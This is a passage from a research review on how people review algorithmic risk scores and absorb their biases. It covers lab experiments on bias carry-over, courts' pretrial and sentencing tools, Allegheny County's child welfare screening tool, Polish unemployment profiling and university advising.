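*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), from a different laboratory, reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the first, 50 people briefly saw sets of 12 faces and judged whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time. The network had exaggerated the slight human bias, apparently because the answers were inconsistent and leaning towards the more common one improved its predictions.

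New participants then did the task with this network. For each set of faces, they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could then change their own. When the two answers differed, they switched about a third of the time. More importantly, the answers they gave before seeing the network's also drifted, from 49.9% "more sad" before they started working with the network to 61% by the last block of trials. A group that saw other people's answers instead showed no such drift. When the researchers told participants that the network was a person, or that other people's answers came from an AI, the drift was smaller than with a network labelled as an AI. So both the network's consistent bias and people's regard for AI seem to have contributed.

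This is a problem for the design that records a judgement before the advice, because earlier advice may already have influenced that judgement. In the worked example, the matched reviewers disagreed with the tool in 55 of the 100 cases it got wrong. If they had already used the tool for a year, their first judgements might have moved towards it, and reviewers who had never seen the tool might have disagreed in 70. Exposure would then have reduced the number of errors caught by 50 instead of 35.

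Drift can also make people's judgments more accurate. In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of the dots in a cloud were moving to the right. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points raised the average bias in their own estimates from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Participants made these estimates before seeing the algorithm's answer, so they were not copying it. They thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the two had influenced them about equally. Reviewers' reports of how much a tool has affected them are therefore weak evidence.

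A third experiment used pictures from Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When the researchers asked it for a photograph of a financial manager, 85% of the results were white men. A hundred people chose which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, before and after viewing either the generated pictures or abstract patterns. Only those who saw the generated pictures chose white men more often afterwards.

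Evidence from outside the laboratory is less clear. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of language models with those of human forecasters across categories of question. The correlation between the two fell from 0.87 before ChatGPT appeared to −0.28 afterwards, though it should have risen if people had been absorbing the models' errors. The mix of questions may have changed, so this is weak evidence against carry-over. People and models also made very similar errors before many forecasters could have consulted a model, probably because the models had learned from what people wrote. An assessor therefore can't conclude from shared mistakes that reviewers got them from the tool.

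### What reviewers can add

People in the tissue experiments corrected the AI most of the time when it was wrong, although the experiments are usually read as a failure of human review. In the second experiment, the AI alone made 10 errors in 60 samples, people working with it made about 3.5, and people working without it made fewer than one. The agency would therefore have done best to leave the tool out, but that result depends on how easy the task was. Where people do badly on their own, as they may in predicting rearrest, people working with the tool could make fewer errors than either would alone.

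*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) reports hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system matched its racial preferences almost exactly. The professionals in Italy and Germany followed their tool much less closely, but this apparently didn't help them. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking its advice, and those who had a tool earned no more than those who worked alone.

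In interviews, some of these professionals said they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's "soft" qualities and particular situation. The experiment could not test this, because it gave them the same six facts about each applicant that the discriminatory tool used. Many laboratory studies share this limitation. A job counsellor or social worker may learn things in conversation that are never entered in the database, and an experiment that leaves out the conversation will underestimate their contribution.

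An agency could test whether reviewers add information that the tool lacks. It would give them only the tool's inputs for a random half of a set of closed cases, and for the other half it would add interview notes or other material the tool did not use. If their overrides are right more often with the extra material, they are adding information. If they override just as often but are right no more often, the material has probably made them more confident without improving their judgment. Reviewers can improve on a tool only where they have such information or understand it better than the tool does, so the test also shows which cases they should spend time on.

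### Learned patterns and causal beliefs

Carry-over shows that people learned a pattern from a tool, but not that they changed their minds about what causes the outcome. The tissue experiments didn't involve beliefs about causes, because the instructions defined a positive sample as one with more cells of a certain colour. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* points out that the AI's error is equivalent to a shifted threshold. The correct threshold is 50% dark cells, while the AI's labels fit a threshold somewhere between 30% and 40%. Someone who had unknowingly adopted the lower threshold would call both the 40% and the 50% samples positive and still get the 30% samples right, which is roughly what participants tended to do.

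The same is true of the faces and the dots. The investors in Bauer and colleagues' experiment who kept giving extra weight to competitiveness may not have thought that making someone less competitive would make them more honest.

To separate the two, a study has to ask about an action that would break the pattern. Take a doctor who has used a pneumonia model for a year. With the model switched off, the assessor asks her for an asthmatic patient's risk of death under the hospital's usual care, and then for the same patient's risk if the hospital sent him home. Her answers might look like one of these invented rows:

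| Doctor | Risk with usual care | Risk if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| Has never used the model | 15% | 30% |
| Has learned the pattern only | 8% | 30% |
| Has taken over the causal theory | 8% | 10% |

The second and third doctors would make the same predictions about hospital patients, so a carry-over test of predictions alone could not distinguish them. The second knows that the low figure depends on the care. The third thinks that asthmatic patients are safe without it, and would be likely to approve a dangerous discharge because of that belief.

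In a full study, researchers would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the model for several months, and ask them both questions before and after, with the model switched off. A third group would see the same patients and their outcomes without the model, since doctors can also learn a pattern from experience. If all the groups still expect a high risk at home, doctors have learned at most a pattern from the model. If that expectation falls only among doctors who used the model, using it has changed a causal belief. Researchers could take further questions of this kind from the belief questionnaire.

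The study should finish with planted errors, including some unsafe discharges of asthmatic patients. If the doctors whose answers about sending patients home have fallen are also the ones who miss these errors, there is good reason to think the borrowed belief is weakening the review. Participants in the carry-over experiments described here were never asked what would happen if someone intervened, so that link is untested in those experiments.

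## Courts, prisons and police

Reviewers in American criminal courts have little time to consider a risk score and few chances to find out whether it was right. At a pretrial hearing, held within days of an arrest, a judge decides whether to keep the defendant in jail until trial, release him on conditions such as bail or electronic monitoring, or release him without conditions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) reports that by 2022, eleven states used a risk tool for this decision statewide, as did 228 counties in other states.

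### What the judge sees

Esthappan studied large urban courts in four counties. A pretrial officer looks up the defendant's record, interviews him and enters the answers into the tool. At the hearing, the officer presents the score, the prosecutor and the public defender each summarize the case and propose an outcome, and the judge rules. Court staff said hearings last from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, most often five. Before the hearing, the judge has only the police report of the arrest. One judge said that when he hasn't had time to prepare, he opens the file at the section with the score, because he can't read the rest.

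Judges have more time at sentencing. They can order a pre-sentence investigation report, in which a probation officer describes the defendant's background. The report can take 60 days or longer in Pennsylvania, and some defendants spend that time in jail.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

A judge who releases a defendant may learn that she misjudged him if he commits a crime, but if she detains him, she cannot learn that the prediction about him was wrong, because he had no chance to stay out of trouble. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

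Suppose a tool rates 100 defendants as high-risk, and the police would rearrest 40 of them if the judge released them all. If she detains 90 and releases ten at random, she may hear of about four rearrests. About 54 of the 90 in jail would not have been rearrested, but no one can tell which. If she instead releases the ten who seem safest to her, and the police rearrest only one, she can't tell from that result whether the score exaggerated the danger or she chose well.

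Nearly all the mistakes that judges hear about are releases of defendants who then hurt someone. One judge told Esthappan that this is a judge's "worst nightmare", and judges in one county spoke of a rule about not ending up in the local newspaper. Esthappan found no similar public criticism of judges who detain low-risk defendants. A study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, which Esthappan cites, suggests that this imbalance affects decisions. After the police arrested a released defendant for a violent crime, judges in the area became more likely to be harsher than the score advised in unrelated cases.

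Detention can also make a prediction look right. People lose jobs and homes when they are detained, and research that Esthappan cites finds that detention leads to more contact with the justice system later. A judge who sees the same man again two years after detaining him may conclude that he was dangerous all along.

Researchers can get around part of the problem by comparing judges. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in court, describes how Kleinberg and colleagues did this in 2018. The court had assigned cases to judges at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. What happened after lenient judges released people therefore suggested what would have happened if strict judges had released some of the people they jailed. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk, mainly of failing to appear in court, almost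 as often as those with a 48% risk. They tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people facing serious charges as dangerous.

The judges' ideas about who is dangerous therefore seem to contain errors that a tool could help correct. But a judge has little chance to discover these errors from her own cases, so she has little reason to change her mind.

### What pretrial judges said about crime

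Esthappan interviewed 27 judges by video between July 2022 and July 2023. They made up 44% of the judges who handled pretrial hearings in the four courts. Esthappan also watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts.

Many of the judges attributed most of the cases they saw to the criminalization of poverty, and thought social services would deal with these defendants' crimes better than punishment would. This is a causal belief about what would reduce crime, and the judges probably did not get it from their tools. All four tools scored age, charges and criminal record. Some also scored schooling, employment, drug use or family life, but a judge would not learn from these factors that services work better than jail. One judge objected to the weight her tool gave to unemployment and a lack of qualifications, because she did not think they made anyone dangerous.

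The belief had a limited effect on the judges' decisions. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Davis, wanted to impose fewer restrictions, but her county had no mental health clinic and nowhere to send homeless people. She said she was "not a social engineer" and more often chose sanctions meant to protect the public, so anyone who inferred her beliefs from her decisions would probably get them wrong.

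In interviews, some judges said they paid attention only to very high or very low scores. Several disregarded a score when they thought it missed something or gave too much weight to an old record. A judge called Garcia said she rejected a recommendation of strict conditions for a 62-year-old man charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack, whose long criminal history gave him a high score. Months later, Esthappan watched her detain a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with a high-capacity magazine. She did so while his lawyer was still arguing for release.

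Her tool did not account for weapons, so she may have been adding useful information, but she may also have been giving the charge too much weight, as the judges in the Kleinberg study did. The man was in jail, so his later conduct could not show whether she was right.

Esthappan concludes that judges cite scores when doing so helps justify punitive decisions and ignore them otherwise. The evidence that judges use scores selectively is good, since they described doing so themselves and Esthappan saw it in court. The claim about punitiveness is less secure, because some of the examples contradict it. A judge called Hall said he cites the score when a victim wants someone locked up and he intends to set a bond instead. Esthappan acknowledges that the interviews cannot measure the effect of scores on who goes to jail.

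### Judges who ignored the tool

Pennsylvania's courts began using a Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020. It adds up points for age, gender, past convictions and similar facts to give a score from 0 to 18, which estimates the risk that a court will convict the person again within three years. Age adds five points for someone under 21 and none for someone over 49. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission reduced the display to a small box on a form, so the judge never sees the score. The box contains "Additional Information" if the risk is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a pre-sentence report, which might help the judge find people suited to a sentence other than prison.

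For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 judges in five counties, three probation officers, and four current or former members of the commission's staff. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the instrument, and neither could remember it affecting a decision to order a report. Other judges did not know where it appeared on the form. One did not believe that the county used such a tool and phoned a supervising judge during the interview. The commission's own figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached took part. They probably knew more about risk tools than most judges, so others may have used the instrument even less.

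Distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason for ignoring the instrument. The judges had settled habits about when to order reports, and nearly half did not find the reports useful. Some who ignored the instrument were enthusiastic about other risk tools. The case is therefore limited as evidence about resistance, because judges who never noticed the instrument were not defending their own theories against it.

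The interviews contain some evidence about the judges' causal ideas. More than half of the judges would have preferred other information, including how different sentences affect reoffending, which a risk score does not measure. In a summary of the study, Pruss gives the example of which interventions work best in drug cases.

Most of the judges cared more about whether a defendant was moving towards violence, had a job or used drugs than about general recidivism risk, which they treated as central to sentencing only for sex crimes. Employment and drug use are also on the list of criminogenic needs, and in some of the counties pre-sentence reports already included a detailed assessment of risks and needs. The judges could have picked up these concerns from the reports or from years of seeing defendants. Pruss's interview guide included questions about which factors mattered most for a sentence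 and for judging the risk of reoffending, but none about what would happen if one of those factors changed. The answers therefore do not separate beliefs about what predicts reoffending from beliefs about what causes it.

### Resistance in a court and two police departments' reasons to comply

*Technologies of Crime Prediction* (Brayne and Christin, 2020) draws on fieldwork in a midsized American criminal court and a large urban police department. Staff in both places feared that algorithms would devalue their experience and let managers watch them more closely. They responded by stalling and by obscuring the data that went into the systems. The lawyers and judges could ignore the tools without consequences, while police officers were under more direct pressure to use them. *Algorithms in practice* (Christin, 2017), an earlier paper on the court fieldwork, compares legal professionals with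 web journalists. In both fields, Christin found a gap between how organizations meant people to use algorithms and how people used them (Stanford News, 2017).

These findings concern work, status and control. A prosecutor might resent a tool because it could let her managers scrutinize her work, whether or not she agrees with what it implies about crime. Brayne and Christin also argue that predictive tools move discretion to less visible parts of an organization. Pruss found some support for this in Pennsylvania, where probation officers had wide discretion in preparing reports and, in one county, also recommended a sentence. If a judge relies on such a report, an assessor needs to ask the probation officer about causes as well as the judge.

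*Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne 2017) is based on two and a half years of observation and interviews at the Los Angeles Police Department. Risk scores had begun to supplement officers' assessments of who was dangerous, and the department increasingly used data for predictive "rather than reactive or explanatory" purposes. Brayne's main findings do not cover officers' opinions about the causes of crime, and officers who plan patrols from a forecast can still have firm opinions about why people steal cars.

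Patrol officers also get a distorted view of outcomes. If software sends them to certain streets, they will find a larger share of the crime there than on streets they rarely visit, which makes the forecast look accurate. If their presence scares burglars away, they see no burglaries and may decide that the software was wrong. Los Angeles ended its predictive policing programmes after public protest, but the replacement shared many of their flaws (Bhuiyan, 2021, *LAPD Ended Predictive Policing Programs amid Public Outcry*).

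Spanish police appear to follow their tool much more closely. VioGén, a system run by Spain's interior ministry, estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the system proposes a risk level, and the officer can change it. The level determines how much protection the police provide. A 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation reported that officers left the automatic score unchanged in about 95% of cases.

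Like any agreement rate, this one does not show whether officers share VioGén's account of partner violence or would miss its errors. Officers may leave a score unchanged because they fear being blamed if they lower it and the woman is then attacked. An officer who disagrees with the system could also change an answer on the questionnaire instead of the final score, and the records would then show agreement. According to Esthappan, researchers have seen court officers elsewhere adjust inputs in this way. An auditor could check for this by having a second officer independently fill in the questionnaire from the same interview.

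Outcomes are hard to interpret here, as they were for the asthmatic pneumonia patients. If a woman gets police protection because of a high score and comes to no harm, the protection may have worked or the score may have been too high.

### Effects on decisions

Stevenson's 2018 study, as Esthappan summarizes it, found that Kentucky judges' use of pretrial risk scores rose sharply, then fell equally sharply when official support for the tool faded. If the scores had changed how judges understood defendants, one might expect more of the increase to last. Judges may instead have gone along with an instruction for a while and then stopped.

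Albright studied Kentucky's bail decisions in 2019. According to Pruss, Albright found that judges rejected the tool's recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The tool widened the racial gap in releases and did not increase releases overall. An average effect near zero therefore does not mean that judges ignored a tool, because it can change who goes to jail while leaving the number of releases almost unchanged.

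Virginia introduced a sentencing tool in 2003 to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from its advice, and that its effect shrank over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that age, marital status, employment and race all predicted these departures. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while Black defendants received longer ones. The scores still had some influence, since sentences differed sharply between people just above and just below the low-risk cutoff.

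Virginia's risk assessment tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had followed it, because youth predicts reoffending, but judges systematically departed from its advice. They may have accepted that young people reoffend more but thought that a 19-year-old deserves less punishment, or that prison would do him more harm. Either way, predicted risk did not displace their other reasons. Pruss, citing Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* (2020), adds that Virginia's judges differed widely in their attitudes to risk assessment and in how well they understood it.

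The best-designed test of a pretrial score is the randomized trial in Dane County, in which Imai, Greiner and colleagues studied 1,891 cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that decisions followed the recommendation 70% of the time when the score was available. But they report no significant difference in the rates of wrongly harsh or wrongly lenient decisions between cases with and without the score. The result was similar for men and women and across racial groups.

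The 70% is only an agreement rate. If the judge's decisions also matched the recommendation in 68% of the cases where she did not see it, the score would have had little effect on her decisions. With about 945 cases in each group and an outcome that occurs in 30% of them, a simple calculation gives the null result a 95% margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points either way. The trial makes a large effect unlikely but could easily have missed a change of two or three points. Seeing the score in only half her cases may also have changed how the judge used it, as Raji and Liu warn.

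Ben-Michael and colleagues later analyzed the trial and found that following the tool's recommendations would have led to more errors and more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's unaided decisions. Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges elsewhere and found that some also made better decisions when they overrode the algorithm. These judges were less likely to release people who were accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating features. Judges whose overrides led to worse decisions were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which hardly predicted misconduct. Both groups used information from the case file, but the second group seems to have had mistaken beliefs about what it meant.

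Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that prediction tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The strongest contrary evidence is Viljoen and colleagues' 2019 meta-analysis of 22 observational studies, which found an odds ratio of 0.63 for incarceration. The review calls this a small reduction, but it would lower a 40% incarceration rate to about 30%. The quality of the studies is a better reason for caution than the size of the effect, since more than half had a serious risk of bias.

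The review's conclusion does not extend to prisons. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report no comparable body of evidence on how parole boards or prison staff respond to scores. They mention a machine-learning system used by Pennsylvania's parole board, the only advanced system they could identify in the field. Parole boards have the same trouble learning from outcomes as pretrial judges.

They also argue that the frequent overrides and Virginia's declining effect should ease fears of automation bias. That is reasonable for the courts researchers have studied, but judges who often override the tool may still have learned from it what kind of person is dangerous.

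### Resistance or a new way of framing the decision

On one reading of this evidence, judges resist the tools and so keep their own theories of crime. Pennsylvania's judges hardly looked at their tool, Virginia's continued to treat youth as a reason for leniency, and many of the judges Esthappan interviewed believed in social services over punishment. If this reading is right, a court has little reason to worry that its judges will pick up causal beliefs from a tool, though the tool it bought may have no effect.

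The other reading is that judges ignore individual scores but still come to think about the decision in terms of "risk". At the start of most hearings Esthappan watched, the judge announced that a "statistically validated risk assessment" guided the day's decisions. Judges who departed from a score said they did so "despite" it, so they were still explaining their decisions in relation to it. In Pennsylvania, where the tool shows no score, one judge told Pruss that the words "Additional Information" could raise concern about how dangerous a defendant was. Low-risk defendants get the same words, so a judge who reacted this way would be wrong about all the low-risk defendants.

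But the law explains much of the talk about risk at pretrial hearings. It requires judges to consider whether a defendant will return to court and whether he endangers the public, and it did so even in places that had no tool. The opening announcement may also be a formality. Sentencing is a better test because judges there can also consider what the offender deserves, so Pruss's argument about domain distortion applies. The Pennsylvania judges mostly did not treat recidivism risk as central to a sentence. That counts against the idea that the tool gave them a new frame, although it was unlikely to do so when few of them noticed it.

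On present evidence, resistance better describes how American judges treat individual scores. Few studies have tested whether the tools have changed how judges frame decisions. The same judge can also resist the scores and frame decisions differently because of the tools. Judge Davis believed that services would reduce crime, but she decided her cases by asking how to protect the public.

Studies could separate the readings by looking for the following differences:

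| Evidence | If judges keep their own approach | If risk becomes the frame |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons judges give before and after the tool arrives | About the same mix | More about future crime, less about the offence or the person's circumstances |
| Reasons in cases without a score | Like those of judges in courts with no tool | Mostly about risk here too |
| Judges appointed after the tool arrived | Reason much as earlier recruits did | Rely more on risk than earlier recruits did |
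| Reasons after the court drops the tool | No change | Risk still dominates |

Esthappan suggests analysing courtroom transcripts to measure the influence of scores. The most convincing study would introduce a sentencing tool to many courts in random order and compare transcripts from courts that have it with those from courts still waiting for it. The researchers would first have to remove any mention of scores from the transcripts, so that the people classifying the judges' reasons don't know which courts have the tool.

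Transcripts record only the reasons judges are willing to give in public, so the researchers should also question them privately about causes. They could describe an unemployed, homeless defendant and ask each judge how likely he is to be rearrested if the court releases him as he is, if it releases him and the county finds him housing, and if it releases him after two months in detention. If judges with the tool come to talk more about risk but their answers to these questions do not change, the tool has changed how they frame the decision but not what they believe causes crime. If they also come to expect a smaller benefit from housing than judges without the tool do, they have probably adopted part of the tool's causal theory.

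## Child welfare and public benefits

Unlike most pretrial judges, a call worker at a child protection hotline hears from the person who is worried about the child and has time to read the records behind a prediction tool's score. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its call workers such a tool in August 2016. For a while, a software fault displayed wrong scores for some families, which let researchers see whether the workers followed the wrong scores.

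### From a phone call to an investigation

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe the first version of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. A case went through four steps:

1. Someone called the hotline to report possible abuse or neglect. The agency had to investigate some calls, such as those about sexual abuse or bodily injury. In most other cases the call worker had a choice.
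2. The worker could look up the children and adults concerned in the county's linked records, which held hundreds of items on past child welfare cases, criminal history and other matters.
3. The tool used the same kinds of records, including those on public welfare and behavioural health. One model estimated the chance that the agency would later remove a child from home, and another the chance of a further call about the child. The tool turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed only the highest score for any child in the case.
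4. The worker decided whether the agency should investigate. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the screen also displayed the label "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn the case away.

The agency itself decides whether to remove a child from home, after an investigation. Suppose callers report 1,000 children in each of two neighbourhoods, and all the children are in equal danger. The agency investigates 600 in the first neighbourhood and 300 in the second, and removes a tenth of those it investigates. Its records then show 60 removals in the first and 30 in the second, so a tool trained on them will rate children in the first as twice as likely to be removed. This predicts the agency's actions well, but a worker who reads it as a measure of danger will think the first neighbourhood is worse for children. The other predicted outcome, a further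 call, depends partly on how readily neighbours and teachers report a family.

The inputs can mislead reviewers in a similar way. A parent treated for depression at a public clinic appears in the county's records, while one who pays a private therapist may not. A worker who often sees high scores for families with long records might come to believe that using public services makes a home less safe.

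### Wrong scores on the screen

The fault was in the live database queries, which returned zeros for some inputs. The displayed score was usually close to the correct one but sometimes far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues used recalculated scores to study 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced, excluding those where the worker had no choice.

The tool changed which referrals workers sent for investigation. They sent about 45% both before and after it was introduced, probably because the agency was already investigating as many as it could. But among cases with a correct removal score of 18 or more, the share they sent rose from 58% to 71%.

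But they did not simply follow the number on the screen:

| On the screen | Cases | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 | Correct score was higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11–15 | All others | around 30% |
| "Mandatory" label | All | 66% |
| "Mandatory" label | Label was wrong | 57% |

If the workers had relied on the score alone, the first two rows would be equal. They sent high-risk cases for investigation as often when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low as when the label appeared. When social workers then visited the families with a displayed score of 11–15, they offered services to more than half of those whose score was too low and to 15% of the others.

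Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high than scores that were too low. They turned away 43% of the wrongly labelled cases, compared with 34% of all labelled cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no such clear difference for overestimates below the highest range of scores. Workers may be more willing to doubt a low score than a high one because they fear leaving a child in danger.

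This is unusually strong evidence of independent checking. The workers were deciding about real families, and no researcher could ethically have planted such errors in live cases. The recalculated scores also made it possible to compare families whose displayed scores matched but whose correct scores differed, which an agency can't do with ordinary agreement rates. However, the fault replaced real entries with zeros, so its effects were not random. It mostly hid the histories of families who had one, and the workers could still read those histories in the records.

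The errors were therefore like the wrong ages in the pneumonia test described earlier, and unlike the unsafe advice about asthma. De-Arteaga and colleagues mainly judged the workers by how closely their decisions matched the model's correct score. A worker who fully accepted the model's view of which families are dangerous would do well by that standard, because she would see the long history, conclude that the family was dangerous and ignore the mistakenly low score. The study doesn't show whether workers would object to a correctly calculated score that was misleading, such as a high score for a mother whose long record consists of requests for help.

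The workers may also have learned from the tool. Before it arrived, they sent 58% of the highest-risk cases for investigation. Afterwards they sent a larger share, and the rate was roughly the same whatever score was displayed. A low score can't have prompted them to investigate, so they may have learned from other cases which histories the model scores as high-risk. But the families whose displayed scores were too low may also have had worse histories than other high-risk families, which could also explain the high rate. The study used records of decisions and did not ask workers what they thought endangers a child.

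### Racial gaps with and without discretion

Cheng and colleagues (2022) compared the workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone, and concluded that the workers had reduced its racial disparities. County staff replied that the researchers had used the wrong data, in which the numbers identifying individual children contained errors, and sent them a new dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations. The new data give these figures for referrals in which workers had a choice:

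| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone, all "high-risk" children | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Tool alone, "mandatory" children only | 32.5% | 20.8% | 11.7 |

Stapleton and colleagues treat the third row as the tool's decisions and say that workers cut the tool's disparity by 10.8 points. The size of that reduction depends on the rule they assume the tool would follow. The county never had a policy of investigating every high-risk child. A rule that covered only "mandatory" cases would have had a smaller disparity, though it would also have investigated far fewer children.

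The gap was also almost the same before the tool was in use. The workers may have noticed that the tool was harsher on Black families and corrected for it, or they may have kept deciding many cases as they always had. Even careless departures from the tool would have narrowed its gap. If workers had followed it in half of all cases and tossed a coin in the rest, the gap would have fallen to about 9 points.

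A smaller gap does not show that the decisions were more accurate either. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the new data, the tool was right for 48.4% and the workers for 50.4%, and Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any claim about which was more accurate. They add that the score can affect the outcome used to check it, since it influences who is investigated. In their interviews, workers also disagreed with the choice of outcomes the tool predicts. A worker deciding whether a child needs help today is not trying to predict whether the agency will remove the child later, so removals are a poor measure of how well she does her job.

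*Better Together?* (2025), a more recent field experiment, found that child protection workers who could see a risk score had a smaller racial disparity in their investigations of low-risk children than workers who could not. This is consistent with the Allegheny result, which compared workers to the tool acting alone. Workers may correct some of the score's errors and also make fewer of their own when they can see it.

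*Better Together?* suggests that the score may have changed the stereotypes that workers rely on when they have no outside benchmark. They may have started judging low-scoring Black children by the average for all low-scoring children. If so, these workers adopted a belief from the tool, and families benefited. But it would be a belief about which children are at risk, and need not involve any view of why. This explanation is a conjecture that a carry-over test could check.

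*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses verbatim transcripts of caseworkers discussing cases, which most of this research lacks. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range, and some pretrial judges have reported doing much the same. If this is common, anything reviewers learn from a tool probably comes from its most extreme scores, so an assessor should first ask about the features of the families who received those scores.

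### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

Polish job centres used a scored questionnaire from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. According to *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025), the government withdrew it after the Constitutional Tribunal found, on procedural grounds, that it breached data protection standards. The software filled in eight of the 24 answers, such as age and education, from existing records, and a counsellor entered the rest after an interview. The software then rated the person's "distance from labour market" and "job readiness". About a third of people fell into the third group, which had no access to the regular programmes and in most cases got no support.

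Counsellors could change the result, but they hardly ever did. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Nearly half of the counsellors (49.3%) had made at least one change, so many knew that they could. They had to justify each change in writing, which took time, and the ministry could inspect what they wrote. The software also showed a warning that it recorded every change.

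The counsellors had little time to form their own view. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. In one short-staffed office an interview took about seven minutes, and staff saw 60 to 70 people a day. The national average in December 2014 was 5.2 minutes, and 69% of interviews in 2015 lasted four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska think that counsellors skipped some of the questions.

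The 0.58% figure understates the counsellors' influence, because they could also choose how to record an answer. One question, about what made it difficult to take up work, had 22 possible answers, including "lack of conviction that I need to work", but none for homelessness or a criminal record. For a homeless person, one counsellor ticked "too much competition" if the main problem was the lack of an address, and lack of "job-seeking skills and self-presentation" if it was hygiene. Another approach was to make sure the person ended up in the third group whatever the score.

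These counsellors knew that the person was homeless, and the questionnaire had not changed their minds. But the record listed competition or poor job-seeking skills as the reason for the person's unemployment, and a colleague who read it later would have no way of knowing about the homelessness. The person could not correct the record, because counsellors had instructions to hide the list of answers and there was no right of appeal. Counsellors could influence the result by choosing the answers, and nobody could check how they chose.

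Polish job centre staff rarely changed the tool's results, but not because they trusted it. An official evaluation found that 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland: Government to scrap controversial unemployment scoring system*. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), a later article based on interviews, documents and statistics, describes staff who were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, and who worked around it instead. Fundacja Panoptykon (2016), a Polish digital rights organisation, had used statistics from 100 labour offices in its 2015 report on the system and recommended a right of appeal, which would at least have forced somebody to look at a case again.

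A questionnaire about their beliefs might have found that many Polish counsellors rejected the tool's account of unemployment, but answering the questionnaire would not have made them more likely to change a profile.

### What college advisers knew about their students

Advisers at Georgia State University could see a software rating of each student's academic risk, but they also met the students regularly and chose how to help them. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied the advisers' logs from a randomized trial that compared 520 students in this programme with 517 who had ordinary advising. Five advisers recorded 5,269 meetings and chose from 20 actions, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling.

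The researchers tested whether the advisers used information that no algorithm could have taken from the university's database. Among students with similar data, they checked whether those who received a particular action later differed from the others in their grades or in whether they stayed enrolled. Such a difference should appear if advisers chose students for an action because of something the students had told them. Five kinds of action showed a difference, and together they suggest that about two thirds of the advisers' actions were "plausibly" aimed with such knowledge. The advisers' notes support this, since they mention money troubles, personal circumstances and career plans.

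Passing the test does not prove expertise. An action that helps everyone would also produce a difference, even if advisers assigned it at random, and Schechtman and colleagues show that data of this kind cannot distinguish this from expertise. They also lacked the risk ratings that advisers saw, so they can't say how often an adviser disagreed with a rating. Students in the programme had a 7% higher graduation rate after six years, but Georgia State was the only one of the eleven institutions in the trial with significant benefits.

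### Conditions for a real check

The three workplaces differ in several ways that could affect a review:

| Condition | Allegheny call workers | Polish counsellors | Georgia State advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information besides the score | The call and the linked records | A short interview, mostly on the tool's own questions | About ten meetings per student over four years |
| Workload | Time to inspect the records | 234 people each, a few minutes per interview | About 170 students each |
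| Obstacle to departing from the tool | Supervisor's approval for "mandatory" cases | Written justification that the ministry could inspect | Advisers chose their own actions |
| Training | Had learned to decide without a score | Guidance on the tool, with warnings about dishonest answers | Special training for the programme |

Access to information from outside the score is probably the most important of these. Allegheny's workers could hardly have noticed a false zero without the call or the original records. The study can't separate the effects of the two, and the records alone might have been enough, because the fault affected only inputs that came from them. The Polish interview gave counsellors less outside information because it was built around the tool's own questions.

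Caseload matters less than the time a reviewer has for each person. The Georgia State advisers each had about three quarters as many people as the Polish counsellors, but they saw the same students repeatedly. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) argues that limited time and resources and organisational pressure largely determine how workers make such decisions, and that isolated laboratory experiments miss these influences.

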